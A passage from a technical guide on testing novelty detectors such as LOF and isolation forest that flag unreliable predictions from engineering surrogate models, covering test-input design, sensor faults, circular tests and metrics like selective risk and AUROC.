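|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off weight | 1.2% | 91% | 72% | 47% |
| Time to climb | 5.3% | 93% | 70% | 45% |
| Runway length | 1.1% | 73% | 76% | 12% |

The last column shows the effect of running the full simulation for every flagged design. Simulating all the designs took almost three hours, while using the networks and simulating only the flagged designs took 2 to 13 minutes.

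The percentages for take-off weight and runway length are based on very few failures. Of the 1,960 test designs, only about 22 had large errors in runway length, and the detector caught about 16 of them. Catching one more or one fewer would change that share by 4 to 5 percentage points. The researchers also set the error limit from each network's validation errors, so a less accurate network got a looser limit. An engineer would set the limit by how much error the design can tolerate, and might get quite different results.

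A simpler check in the study, which compares a prediction with the known results for neighbouring designs, caught only 2 to 10 per cent of large errors. But Ben Braiek and colleagues paired it with a different predictive model, a Gaussian process, which was less accurate than the networks, so the two detectors were not tested on the same errors. Although a Gaussian process also estimates its own uncertainty, these estimates were no higher for predictions with large errors than for the rest.

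Two senior aircraft engineers who reviewed the results explained that a small share of bad predictions matters because an automated search passes on a single best design. If 3 to 5 per cent of predictions are unreliable, the search can select an inefficient design, and nobody may notice for quite a while.

### Reactor transients

In *Model Agnostic Reliability Quantification of Machine Learning Models*, published by Idaho National Laboratory, Chen, Dinh and Bao (2023) report how many predictions a distance-based check accepted and rejected, and how many in each group were wrong. They simulated a reactor in which one of two coolant pumps loses speed. A neural network predicted the highest temperature at the centre of the fuel from the coolant flow and the temperature above the core. The error limit was 10 °C.

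Their measure, LADDR, gives each prediction a relative reliability of

$$R = e^{-2D},$$

where $D$ is a scaled distance to the nearest training point. The reliability is 1 at a training point and falls towards 0 with distance. The engineer sets the scale for each variable by choosing how far from a training point the reliability should fall to 0.2. The researchers accepted predictions with a reliability above 0.5, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary.

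In the familiar test scenario, the failing pump kept more than half its speed, as in the training data. In the unfamiliar one, it slowed to below 39 per cent or stopped.

| | Familiar scenario | Unfamiliar scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions tested | 19,475 | 14,535 |
| Errors above 10 °C | 24% | 27% |
| Share of those errors caught | 87% | 90% |
| Coverage | 74% | 50% |
| Flags that were false alarms | 19% | 52% |
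| Accepted predictions that were wrong | 4.4% | 5.5% |

The check greatly reduced the share of wrong predictions in both scenarios. However, it rejected about twice as large a share of the network's predictions in the unfamiliar scenario, even though the network was only slightly less accurate there. More than half of those rejections were false alarms, so if an engineer had run the full simulation for each flagged input, most of those simulations would have confirmed good predictions.

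Chen and colleagues deliberately made the network inaccurate so that the check would have plenty of errors to catch. The distance included the fuel temperature as well as the two inputs, so a prediction could get a low reliability because it disagreed with the training results for similar inputs, even if the inputs were familiar. In the bracket example, a prediction of 200 megapascals at 14 kilonewtons would be far from the training run at that load, which gave 140. LOF fitted only to loads can't detect this kind of error.

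An engineer could give LOF the same advantage by adding the model's prediction as a variable. This would help most with a model that fits its training data poorly. A well-trained model's predictions rarely differ much from its training examples, so the extra variable would reveal fewer errors, and the rates in the table may be too optimistic for such a model.

### Holes in process data

Real process data can have gaps like the one between 4 and 12 kilonewtons in the bracket's training loads. Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models through topological data analysis*, examined about 10,000 records from a plant in Priolo, Italy, that recovers sulphur from refinery gases. The 20 input variables were five gas and air flows, each measured at four times.

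To find gaps, they used persistent homology, which links all points within a certain distance of each other and gradually increases that distance. A real hole in the data stays open over a wider range of distances than an accidental one. The plant data contained several lasting holes and a separate cluster. Checking that each flow was within its training range would not have kept an optimiser out of the holes.

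A convex hull is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data, so it can include regions where there are no data. In two dimensions, it is the outline of a rubber band stretched around the points. Researchers compared it with a one-class support vector machine, whose boundary can follow dents and exclude holes. They trained neural networks to imitate a known function on eight artificial data sets, then searched for each network's lowest prediction within each boundary.

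| Shape of the data | Error at the optimum, convex hull | Error at the optimum, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 8.52 | 0.11 |
| Two circles | 3.65 | 0.01 |
| Box | 2.14 | 0.07 |
| Box with a hole | 1.65 | 0.70 |
| Circle with a hole | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Two ovals | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Oval | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Second box | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the banana case, the search with the convex hull ended in the empty space inside the curve. The network predicted −5.2 there, but the true value was about 3.3. The search with the tighter boundary found a slightly less favorable prediction of −4.3, which was almost correct.

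Schweidtmann and colleagues recommend the convex hull when persistent homology finds no holes or separate clusters, and the support vector machine otherwise. But a banana shape has neither holes nor separate clusters, and their analysis could not distinguish it from a box or an oval. Following the rule would therefore mean using the convex hull on the shape where it produced the largest error. Always using the support vector machine, which draws a tighter boundary, would avoid this but slow the search.

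These errors come only from the artificial data. The researchers had no physical model of the sulphur plant, so they could not check whether predictions in the holes in its data were wrong. They did not test LOF or isolation forest, but the bracket calculations suggest that LOF, with a small enough $k$, would detect such holes better than isolation forest.

### Applying the results elsewhere

The trials that compared detectors with actual prediction errors mostly used density, distance or sensitivity, while those that compared LOF with isolation forest tested fault detection. Luan and colleagues fitted both to a neural network's hidden layers, but measured how well they recognised unfamiliar inputs. Yu and colleagues provided more direct evidence from materials models, in which filtering by either score removed large errors more often than chance.

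General benchmarks of anomaly detection are even less direct evidence, because their anomalies are labelled cases such as diseases or equipment faults, and they involve no predictive model. No method consistently does best on them either, as Hennhöfer and Preisach's tests on public data showed.

Some findings, such as the levelling-off of isolation forest scores, should hold in any application because they follow from how the algorithm works. The measured rates are much less likely to apply elsewhere. In the reactor study, the share of the check's flags that were false alarms rose from 19 to 52 per cent when only the severity of the pump failure changed.

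The amount of data needed is also hard to predict. In a 2025 industry talk, an engineer at Schaeffler, a bearing manufacturer, reported that standard outlier detectors did not work with about 3.4 samples per input dimension, which would be 68 training runs for a model with 20 inputs. Yet the actuator benchmark had 1.4 training records per feature, and LOF clearly separated the normal and novel records. A few records were enough because the normal vibration was steady and the change was large. Simulation runs spread thinly over a wide design range lack such a steady pattern, so a detector that works on 100 vibration records may fail on 100 simulation runs.

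## Choosing test inputs that resemble real failures

A detector's results in one application are little evidence of how it will perform in another, so engineers have to test it on their own model. They usually test a predictive model on a random share of the data set aside before training. That does not work for a novelty detector, because a random hold-out set contains almost no novelties.

Suppose an engineer has simulated the bracket at 1,000 random loads between 0 and 16 kilonewtons and holds out 200. Each held-out load has a 2/801 chance of falling outside the range of the other 800. An average of about 0.5 held-out loads will therefore be outside that range, typically by about 0.02 kilonewtons, so a detector that never flagged anything would do very well on this set. The hold-out set is still useful for setting a threshold and counting false flags.

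Duplicate data make a random test even easier. *Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) found so much duplication in a solar cell database that models could score well on random splits by memorizing recipes from the training data. Neural networks and tree-based models performed similarly on less strict splits, but the networks did much better on cells from institutions absent from the training data.

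A better test starts with a list of ways the application can leave its training conditions. Maintenance logs, planned design changes and an optimiser's past proposals can all suggest entries. For the bracket, the list might look like this:

| What may happen in service | Test inputs | Source of the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| A customer needs a heavier load | 17, 18, 19 kN and so on, past the buckling load | Full simulation, plus a few experiments |
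| A load falls between the two simulated groups | 5 to 11 kN | Full simulation |
| A designer puts a familiar load on the wrong familiar thickness | 12 to 16 kN on a 10 mm bracket | Full simulation |
| The supplier changes the alloy | All runs for one alloy, kept out of training | Runs already on file |
| The load sensor drifts or jams | Recorded loads, shifted or frozen | Stress in the original record |
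| A batch of bad runs enters the detector's data | Many loads close to 100 kN | Full simulation of a few |
| The bracket cracks | Ordinary loads on cracked brackets | Experiment or later inspection |

### Beyond the range of one variable

To test an excursion, the engineer picks several real runs near the end of a variable's range, then moves that variable outwards in small steps while keeping the others fixed. Running the full simulation at each step shows where the model's error first exceeds the limit. The engineer can then compare that point with the point where the detector starts to flag inputs.

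With $k=2$ and scikit-learn's default threshold of 1.5, LOF starts to flag bracket loads at 17.5 kilonewtons. The straight-line model from the earlier example stays accurate until the bracket buckles at 60, so for that model every flag between 17.5 and 60 is a false alarm. A model made of decision trees predicts about 160 megapascals for every load above 16, and its error exceeds the 5-megapascal limit at 16.5 kilonewtons. LOF misses the tree model's failures between 16.5 and 17.5. An isolation forest gives all of these loads the same score as the training load of 16, so no threshold can flag them without also flagging that training load.

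The simulation also has to be valid at the new loads. If it leaves out buckling, it will match the straight line at 100 kilonewtons, and the test will count a dangerous prediction as correct. A few physical experiments can reveal this error.

Frieden, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Operators for Design-Space Surrogate Modeling of Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robots*, ran such a test on models of flexible robot arms that bend when tendons pull on them. They trained four neural networks on 80,000 simulated designs, and raised every design parameter up to 20 per cent past the upper end of its training range, in bands 5 percentage points wide. Each band had 1,000 designs, and a physics solver supplied the true shapes.

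In the first band, prediction accuracy rose, in some cases from about 90 to 97 per cent. Some of the new designs were stiffer, so they bent less and their shapes were easier to predict. A detector that flagged everything just past the range would have set aside some of the networks' best predictions. Further outside the range, the networks' errors grew at different rates, and the network that had been most accurate within the range became the least accurate.

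Because all the parameters changed together, the results can't show which of them caused the later errors. Changing them together also makes the unusual designs easier to detect. An isolation forest may give a high score to a design that is extreme in every variable but miss a design that is extreme in only one. Engineers should test each variable separately before combining them.

If new simulations are too expensive, an engineer can withhold the largest values in the existing data from training and test the model on them. *How Far Does a Random Forest Generalize from a 54-Run LAMMPS+SPICA Benchmark?* (Pedersen, Ramalho and Andrijauskas, 2026) applies this test to a random forest that predicts how long a molecular simulation will take on a supercomputer when the work is divided among different numbers of machines, processes and threads (parallel strands of work within a process). For each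 of these settings, the researchers trained the model on every possible selection of smaller values, then checked how often it picked the fastest configuration at a larger value.

| Setting | Fastest configuration found, at each withheld value |
|---|---|
| Threads per process | 2: 100%; 4: 100%; 8: 0% |
| Processes | 32: 100%; 64: 93%; 128: 96%; 256: 22%; 512: 59% |
| Machines | 2: 0%; 4: 67%; 8: 86% |

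Each value is double the one before, so a detector that used the logarithms of the settings would treat every step as the same size. The sharpest failures came where a step crossed a hardware boundary. Eight threads fill a block of processor cores, and 256 processes no longer fit on one machine. No measure of distance from the training data can reveal such a boundary. An engineer who knows of one, such as a buckling load or a melting point, should therefore test inputs on both sides of it.

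The study had only 18 configurations, and the three results for threads come from one, three and seven training selections. These results are better evidence of where the model fails than of how often. Pedersen and colleagues point out that their model cannot flag inputs outside its training data, so users have to know the boundaries of that data themselves.

### Gaps in the data

An engineer can create a gap by withholding every run in a middle band of a variable's range, then refitting both the predictive model and the detector. The withheld runs serve as test inputs whose true answers are already known. Widening the band gradually shows how large a gap the model can predict across accurately and how large the gap must be before the detector flags points inside it. Isolation forest often scores points in the middle of a gap as normal, and LOF does too if $k$ is too large for the groups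 on either side.

The refitted model is trained on less data than the one that will go into service, so this tests the method and not the final model. A few new simulations in the actual gaps in the data can test the final model directly.

Giacomini and Huerta (2025), in *A surrogate model for topology optimisation of elastic structures via parametric autoencoders*, measured how much it matters where the missing data lie. Topology optimisation decides where to put a limited amount of material to make a structure as stiff as possible. Their network predicts the finished layout from the position and angle of the load. They had 2,700 layouts from a full optimiser, covering 45 load positions and 60 angles, and trained the network twelve times, each time withholding a different part of the data.

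| Loads kept out of training | Relative mean squared error |
|---|---|
| A random tenth (average of five splits) | 11.6% |
| Two clusters surrounded by training data | 13.0% and 13.3% |
| All angles at the middle of the right-hand edge | 28.8% |
| All angles at the left end of the bottom edge | 35.6% |
| The three hardest regions | 41.8%, 44.0% and 60.0% |
| Average of all twelve withheld sets | 29.4% |

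Errors this large did not appear in the random splits. Withholding only one region could also have misled the researchers, because depending on the region, they might have concluded that missing data barely affect the error or that missing data multiply it by five.

Whether these errors make a prediction untrustworthy depends on its use. Giacomini and Huerta took one load from each of five difficult sets and used the predicted layout as the starting point for an optimisation that enforces the physical equations. The final designs had compliance (a measure of how much a structure gives under load) within 4 per cent of the full optimiser's and took 53 per cent fewer steps on average. For that use, flags on these five predictions would have been false alarms. The predicted layouts had 35 to 220 per cent more compliance than the optimum, so anyone planning to build one without further optimisation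 would have needed the flags.

### New combinations of familiar values

Swapping values between runs is an easy way to make unseen combinations of inputs. If an engineer combines the load from one run with the thickness from another, each value already appears in an existing run, so checking each input's range separately cannot detect that the combination is new. The engineer then discards combinations that are physically impossible or close to an existing run, and simulates the rest.

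In the earlier data set, thin brackets carried light loads and thick ones heavy loads. Swapping the loads puts the heavy ones on thin brackets, where the stress is at least three times the highest in the training data. These inputs test for missed failures. The swap also puts light loads on thick brackets, where the stress is low and a good model may predict it accurately, so these inputs test for false alarms.

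Isolation forest is especially weak at detecting new combinations of input values, as the 12-point example in *Isolation Forest in Novelty Detection Scenario* showed. LOF can detect them, but only with suitable scaling, so the test has to use the same units and scaling as the detector in service.

Twenty variables form 190 pairs, too many to explore thoroughly with a slow simulation. Strongly correlated pairs are a good place to start, because their data leave the most empty space within the two variables' individual ranges.

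### Withheld materials, machines and regimes

A new alloy or machine can change many variables at once, including some that nobody recorded. To imitate this, engineers withhold all the data from one alloy, machine or operating regime, test on those data, and repeat with each of the others. They should define the groups by facts such as the supplier, serial number or date. Each time, they must recompute anything derived from data, including the scaling and the threshold, without the withheld group.

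According to Citrine Informatics' *Model Validation via (LOCO) CV* (2026), materials scientists tend to measure many small variations on a few successful materials, then use a model to look for something quite different. Random tests can therefore overestimate how well the model will do. For solar cells, *Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics* recommends withholding all data from some institutions, or testing only on data newer than the training data, before claiming that a model generalises.

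Some records don't fit into a single group. *Benchmarking bandgap prediction in semiconductors under experimental and realistic evaluation settings* (2026) sorted 1,705 materials into categories by the elements they contained and removed 451 that fitted several categories or none, so that no category could leak into another. This makes the test cleaner, but an engineer should still test the mixed cases separately if they will occur in service.

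This family of test inputs shows when the detector's inputs omit a relevant variable, such as the alloy. It can also expose LOF's tendency to accept inputs in sparse regions, if the withheld machine runs under conditions where the remaining data are sparse.

### Faulty sensors

To simulate a sensor fault, the engineer corrupts the inputs of records with known outcomes and leaves the outcomes unchanged, because the physical load on a bracket does not change when its sensor drifts. A change in the bracket itself can alter the true outcome, so it needs a new simulation or measurement.

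Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, give a method for simulating eight kinds of fault, each with a severity from 0 to 1. At full severity, drift shifts a reading by 0.75 standard deviations, random noise has a standard deviation of 1, and a spike reaches 7.5. A stuck sensor can stay frozen for almost the whole record, and a gap can remove half of it. For most faults, higher severity also affects more sensors, up to half of them. The researchers chose these limits to make data sets comparable, not to match how often faults occur, and they advise checking a model against the faults recorded on the system where it will run.

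They tested forecasting models rather than novelty detectors, and found that the models could rank differently under faults than on clean data. The same method works for testing a detector, because it supplies both the corrupted input and the correct answer.

Small shifts in the input are the hardest for LOF and isolation forest to detect. If a load sensor reads 1 kilonewton too high, a true load of 14 kilonewtons appears as 15, which matches a training run exactly. The prediction is 10 megapascals too high, twice the error limit, but the input looks normal. Comparing the reading with a second sensor's can reveal the fault.

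*Tureis* (2026), a study of faults in smart-home sensors, notes that a stuck value can be inside or outside the expected range. A test should include both, for example by freezing the sensor at its last valid reading and at the top of its scale. Isolation forest may miss even the top-of-scale value if the scale extends far beyond the training data. Neither detector can recognise a sensor stuck at a valid value from a single reading, but adding the variation over the last few minutes as an input would help, because it drops to zero when a sensor sticks.

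Tests for slow drift must also keep the readings in time order. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025) criticises random sampling and ordinary cross-validation as unrealistic for drifting sensors. Both can mix early and late readings, so the training data already contain the drift. Fitting on the first months and testing on later ones avoids this. Periodic comparison with a reference sensor supplies the true values.

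### Clusters of similar novelties

One cause can produce many similar novel inputs, such as a batch of simulations with the wrong units. The size of the batch affects detection only if some of it enters the data used to fit the detector. An engineer can test this effect by adding 1, 5, 20 and then 100 examples of one bad condition to the fitting data, refitting the detector each time, and scoring further examples of the same condition. Simulating a few of these further examples shows whether the model's predictions for them are wrong.

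Testing with clustered failures exposes LOF's weakness when a cluster has more than $k$ members. Isolation forest is usually less sensitive to such clusters. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, found this pattern in data from a water-treatment plant. When they added recorded attacks to the supposedly normal training data, detectors based on local density or distance deteriorated most, while isolation forest remained relatively stable.

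For LOF and most of the other detectors, the added examples and the test examples came from a random split of the same recordings. Some of the added attacks may therefore have been almost identical to attacks in the test, which would particularly harm the results of a method that relies on near neighbours. An engineer can measure this effect by repeating the test with bad examples from a separate incident.

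### Familiar inputs with wrong predictions

Inputs that resemble the training data but get wrong predictions also belong in the test, because leaving them out would make any novelty detector look better than it is.

Engineers can collect some test inputs by running the full simulation on a random sample of ordinary inputs and keeping those where the model's error exceeds the limit. They can create others by changing something the inputs don't record, such as by adding a crack to a bracket simulated under a load of 14 kilonewtons. For a worn pump, they learn the true answer later, when someone measures the flow.

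Test inputs can also imitate a search for better designs, such as a material that outperforms every known one. *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) includes such a test, using materials from the same structural groups as the training data but with property values outside the training range. The inputs can look familiar even though the correct answer is unlike any in the training data.

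### Circular tests

The way researchers choose a test set can favour one detector. In *A fully GPU-based workflow for building physics emulators of hypersonic flows* (2026), researchers trained neural networks to predict the flow through scramjets, engines for flight above about five times the speed of sound. They described each design by 15 geometry settings and its flight speed, and fitted an isolation forest with 100 trees to these values. They used the 10 per cent of designs that the forest scored as most anomalous as the out-of-distribution set, and split the rest at random into training, validation and ordinary test sets.

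This split suited the researchers' purpose of comparing networks on unusual designs. The most accurate network had a pressure error of 2.1 per cent on the ordinary test designs and 3.1 per cent on the unusual ones. But the split could not fairly test isolation forest as a detector, because the forest that chose the unusual designs would rank them all above the others, giving an AUROC of 1 by construction. Designs in gaps in the data, or with new combinations of values, could get normal scores and stay with the ordinary data, where most would become training examples. The researchers checked their split by plotting the forest's scores for each set, but this could not reveal designs that the forest had scored wrongly.

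The bracket example shows how badly a circular test can mislead. Suppose the data contain an eleventh run, at 8 kilonewtons, and the engineer uses a large isolation forest to pick the two most unusual loads. These are 0 and 16, because the forest's average depth for the load of 8 is slightly greater. If the engineer then tests how well each detector finds those two loads, isolation forest has an AUROC of 1 and LOF with $k=2$ has one of 0.56, partly because LOF ranks the isolated load of 8 first. If the engineer instead decides in advance that 8 is the novelty, LOF has an AUROC of 1 and isolation forest has one of 0.8.

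Distance-based detectors can get a similar advantage. One of the splits in *Benchmarking bandgap prediction in semiconductors under experimental and realistic evaluation settings* divides the materials into eight clusters and sets aside the 189 in the cluster farthest from the overall average. That is a reasonable test for a predictive model, but it would favor a detector that measures distance from the average, because the cluster was chosen for that distance.

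The remedy is to choose the test inputs before computing any detector's scores. For the scramjets, engineers could withhold the highest flight speeds or the steepest intake ramps, then use the full simulation to find which of those designs the network predicts badly.

### Inputs chosen by an adversary

An adversary can search for inputs that cause a wrong prediction but still get a normal novelty score. Tests with natural novelties and random sensor faults do not measure how well a detector catches such inputs, so a system that someone might attack needs separate tests with adversarial inputs.

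*Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Frederickson, Moore and colleagues, 2018) examines attackers who insert a few harmful points into a model's training data. Simple outlier detectors easily found the most damaging points. When the attacker also kept the points close to legitimate data, the detectors, including LOF and isolation forest, mostly stopped ranking them as the most unusual, but the points did less damage. Although the study covered only poisoned training data, this trade-off suggests a test that could also be used for inputs to a model already in service. The test would give the tester full knowledge of the detector and its threshold, then measure how large an error the tester can cause without raising a flag.

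## Measuring the detector and deciding whether to use it

Engineers should decide what would make them accept a detector before they see its results, because with results in hand they can usually find a threshold or a measure that makes it look useful. For the bracket model, the criteria might be:

- The error limit is 5 megapascals.
- A flagged design goes to the full simulation, which takes three hours.
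- At most 1 per cent of the accepted predictions may be outside the error limit.
- The team can run at most 700 extra simulations for every 10,000 predictions.

The fallback belongs on this list because a flag is useful only if something safer can replace the prediction. A design office can wait three hours for a simulation, but a vehicle needs a faster fallback. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a statistical way to certify AI systems, in which a monitor triggers a "minimum risk maneuver" when conditions move outside those the certificate covers. Software engineers call a classifier that can withhold its answer a fail-controlled classifier. When it withholds a wrong answer, the rest of the system has to be able to work without an answer.

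### Separate data for each decision

Testing a detector takes four sets of data, and no input should be in more than one of them.

| Data | What engineers use it for | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting | Training the predictive model and fitting the detector | Training inputs |
| Tuning | Choosing the detector, its variables and its settings | Ordinary inputs and likely failures, with true answers |
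| Calibration | Setting the threshold | Ordinary inputs |
| Final test | Measuring the finished system once | Ordinary inputs and likely failures, with true answers |

Engineers should fit the detector only to the predictive model's training inputs, because otherwise it will accept conditions that are new to the model. When the data are split, related records, such as readings from one day or designs from one optimiser search, should go into the same set.

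Tuning and testing on the same failures makes a detector look better than it is. Suppose an engineer tries 20 settings that each catch 75 per cent of failures in the long run, and measures each on 200 failures. If the results varied independently, the best setting would catch about 161 of the 200, or 81 per cent, by luck alone. Similar settings tend to catch the same failures, so the real exaggeration is usually smaller.

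Before the final test, the engineer freezes everything that affects a flag, including the scaling, the software version, the threshold and the fitted detector. For an isolation forest, this means saving the trees, because refitting with another random seed produces a different forest. If the engineer changes $k$ because the final test went badly, those test data have become tuning data, and the next version needs new test data.

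### Missed failures, false alarms and accepted errors

Suppose the bracket model makes 10,000 predictions in the final test, and the full simulation shows that 200 of them are outside the error limit. The detector catches 150 of these and wrongly flags 490 others.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the error limit | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Within the error limit | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
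| Total | 640 | 9,360 | 10,000 |

The missed-failure rate is the share of untrustworthy predictions that the detector fails to flag, here 50 of 200, or 25 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable predictions that it flags, 490 of 9,800, or 5 per cent. Coverage is the share of all predictions that it does not flag, 9,360 of 10,000, or 93.6 per cent.

Researchers who study models that can decline to answer call the error rate among accepted predictions the selective risk. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines it as

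$$R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell\, g]}{\mathbb{E}[g]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all inputs, $\ell$ is the loss from a prediction, and $g$ is 1 if the system accepts the prediction and 0 if it does not. For an engineer with an error limit, $\ell$ is 1 when the error exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. The denominator is then the coverage, and $R$ is 50/9,360, or 0.53 per cent.

Only 23 per cent of the flags are correct, but the share of bad predictions among those the team uses has fallen from 2 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. Flagging 640 inputs at random would have caught about 13 failures and left the rate at 2 per cent. The team has to run 640 simulations, or about 4.3 for each failure caught. That takes 1,920 hours of computing, compared with 30,000 hours for simulating all 10,000 designs. The detector meets both numerical criteria.

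The decision to use the detector also depends on which failures it missed. The 200 might consist of 120 heavy loads, 40 heavy loads on thin brackets and 40 cracked brackets. If the detector caught all of the first group, 30 of the second and none of the third, the total would still be 150. The overall miss rate of 25 per cent would be correct for the second group, but the rates for the first and third would be zero and 100 per cent. No threshold is likely to help with the cracks, which need a separate inspection. Engineers should therefore report a miss rate for each family of test inputs as well as the total.

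A low error rate among accepted predictions can also come from a better model rather than a better detector. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) points out that an ensemble can have a lower selective risk than a single model because it makes fewer errors to begin with. If a better bracket model had 100 untrustworthy predictions instead of 200, the error rate after filtering would fall to 0.27 per cent even if the detector's miss and false-alarm rates stayed the same. Reporting the error rate before and after filtering, together with the miss rate, separates the two effects.

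Generalised risk divides the accepted errors by all the inputs, including the flagged ones. In the example it is 50/10,000, or 0.50 per cent, almost the same as the selective risk. The two differ more when coverage is low. If a stricter detector accepted only 2,000 predictions and 50 of those were wrong, the generalised risk would still be 0.50 per cent, but the selective risk would be 2.5 per cent. The selective risk is therefore more useful to an engineer who uses each accepted prediction, while the generalised risk is more useful to someone counting how many wrong predictions get through in a year.

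### Why AUROC cannot settle the question

Two detectors can have the same AUROC even though one is much more useful than the other. Suppose detector A scores half of the 200 failures higher than any acceptable prediction, and scores the other half no differently from acceptable predictions. Detector B spreads the scores of all 200 failures evenly among those of the higher-scoring half of the acceptable predictions. Both have an AUROC of 0.75.

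| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Failures caught at a 5% false-alarm rate | 105 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| False-alarm rate needed to catch 95% of failures | 90% | 47.5% |

A is far better for a team that can run only a few hundred extra simulations. B is better if missing a failure is so serious that the detector has to catch 95 per cent of failures, but it would then flag nearly half of all good predictions, which hardly anyone would want.

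AUROC also doesn't change with how common failures are, but the share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common failures are, as with the damaged bearings. *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection* (2023) repeats a warning that AUROC can mislead when there are unequal numbers of right and wrong predictions. It instead uses risk–coverage curves, which plot the selective risk at every level of coverage.

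Researchers often reduce such a curve to the area beneath it, but they disagree about which risk to plot. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) favours generalised risk, because a single confident mistake can dominate the selective risk when coverage is low. If a system accepts only the 100 most trusted of 10,000 predictions and one of those is wrong, the selective risk is 1 per cent and the generalised risk is 0.01 per cent. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) uses selective risk for its main summary because that measure emphasises confident mistakes. The two measures ranked methods similarly in that study, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

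The dispute matters less to an engineer, who will run the detector at one threshold. An area averages over many coverage levels the team would never use. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of systems that can decline to answer scientific questions, reports the error rate at 80 and 90 per cent coverage as well as the area. The bracket team could report its error rate at 93 per cent coverage, the lowest its simulation budget allows. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes evaluation at a single cut-off as typical for classifiers that can decline to answer.

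### How many failures to test

A detector that catches every failure in a small test may still miss many in service. If its true miss rate is $p$, the chance that it catches all of $n$ independent failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. Catching 30 out of 30 failures supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 10 per cent. A claim of less than 1 per cent needs about 300 failures with no misses, and any miss raises that number.

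| Failures missed in the test | Failures needed to support a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

In the 10,000-prediction example, the detector missed 50 of 200 failures, so the upper bound on the miss rate is about 30 per cent. The upper bound on the error rate among accepted predictions is about 0.68 per cent, which is still within the 1 per cent criterion.

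Collecting failures can take a long time. If 2 per cent of ordinary predictions are untrustworthy, an engineer has to simulate about 15,000 random inputs to find 300 failures, which takes 45,000 hours. Deliberately chosen test inputs produce failures much faster, but the resulting miss rate applies only to that mixture of failures. An engineer who tests 290 very heavy loads and 10 unfamiliar combinations learns little about the miss rate for unfamiliar combinations.

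Calculating the sample size before the test also shows whether a target is realistic. *Bounding the Black Box* recommends doing this with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average of bounded quantities can be from its true value, but the inequality is a poor choice for showing that something is rare. The paper's example is a failure rate of one in a billion with 99 per cent confidence. If no failures occur, the exact formula requires about 4.6 billion independent tests, which would take 53 days at 1,000 tests a second. For the same result, Hoeffding's inequality requires about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ tests, which would take roughly 73 million years at that speed. For a limit of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, it requires about 15,000 tests instead of 299.

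All these numbers assume independent failures. Suppose the 300 failures come from 30 optimiser searches, with ten similar designs from each. If the detector catches one design in a search, it will probably catch the other nine, so they add little evidence. A common approximation divides the number of cases by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of cases in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group. With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the 300 failures count as about 55, and the upper bound on the miss rate rises from 1 to about 5.5 per cent. If the designs within each search always give the same result, there are really only 30 cases. Three hundred consecutive readings from three sensor faults could be worth as little as three, which leaves an upper bound of 63 per cent.

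### Comparison with simpler checks

LOF and isolation forest need to outperform checks that are easier to build and explain. The simplest is a range check on each variable. Another is the distance to the nearest training run. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the average of the training data, taking account of how much the variables vary and how they are correlated:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}.$$

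Here $\mu$ is the average training input and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records the variances and correlations. With one variable, $D$ is just the number of standard deviations from the average. On the ten bracket loads, the checks give these results:

| Check | New load of 8 | New load of 20 | New load of 100 | Highest value for a training load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range check | Inside | Outside | Outside | Inside |
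| Distance to nearest other run (kN) | 4 | 4 | 84 | 1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0 | 1.9 | 14.9 | 1.3 |
| LOF, k = 2 | 2.67 | 3.00 | 56.3 | 1.25 |
| Isolation forest | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Nearest-run distance separates all three new loads from the training loads, as LOF does, but does not require choosing $k$. The range check catches two of the three, while isolation forest catches none without also flagging training loads. Mahalanobis distance ranks the load of 8 as the most normal input possible, because 8 is exactly the average of two groups that are both far from it.

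On other data, Mahalanobis distance can be the best of these checks. For the two temperature sensors with a correlation of 0.99, the distance is 1.0 when both readings are one standard deviation above average, and 14.1 when one is a standard deviation above and the other a standard deviation below. An engineer would not need to know in advance that the difference between the sensors was the useful feature.

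The comparison should also include ensemble disagreement, because it depends on the predictions and not just the inputs. The engineer can train perhaps five versions of the predictive model with different random seeds and use the standard deviation of their predictions as the score.

To compare checks fairly, the engineer should run them on the same data, let each flag the same share of inputs, and record which failures each one catches. Suppose LOF catches 150 of 200 failures, nearest-run distance catches 148, and 138 of these are caught by both. LOF alone then catches 12 and the distance alone catches 10. That difference could easily be chance, so it gives no reason to prefer the more complicated method. Two checks are still worth combining when they miss different failures, even if neither is much better than the other. Here, using both would catch 160 of the 200 failures, but the engineer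 would have to check whether the additional false alarms still fit the budget.

### Repeated runs over seeds and settings

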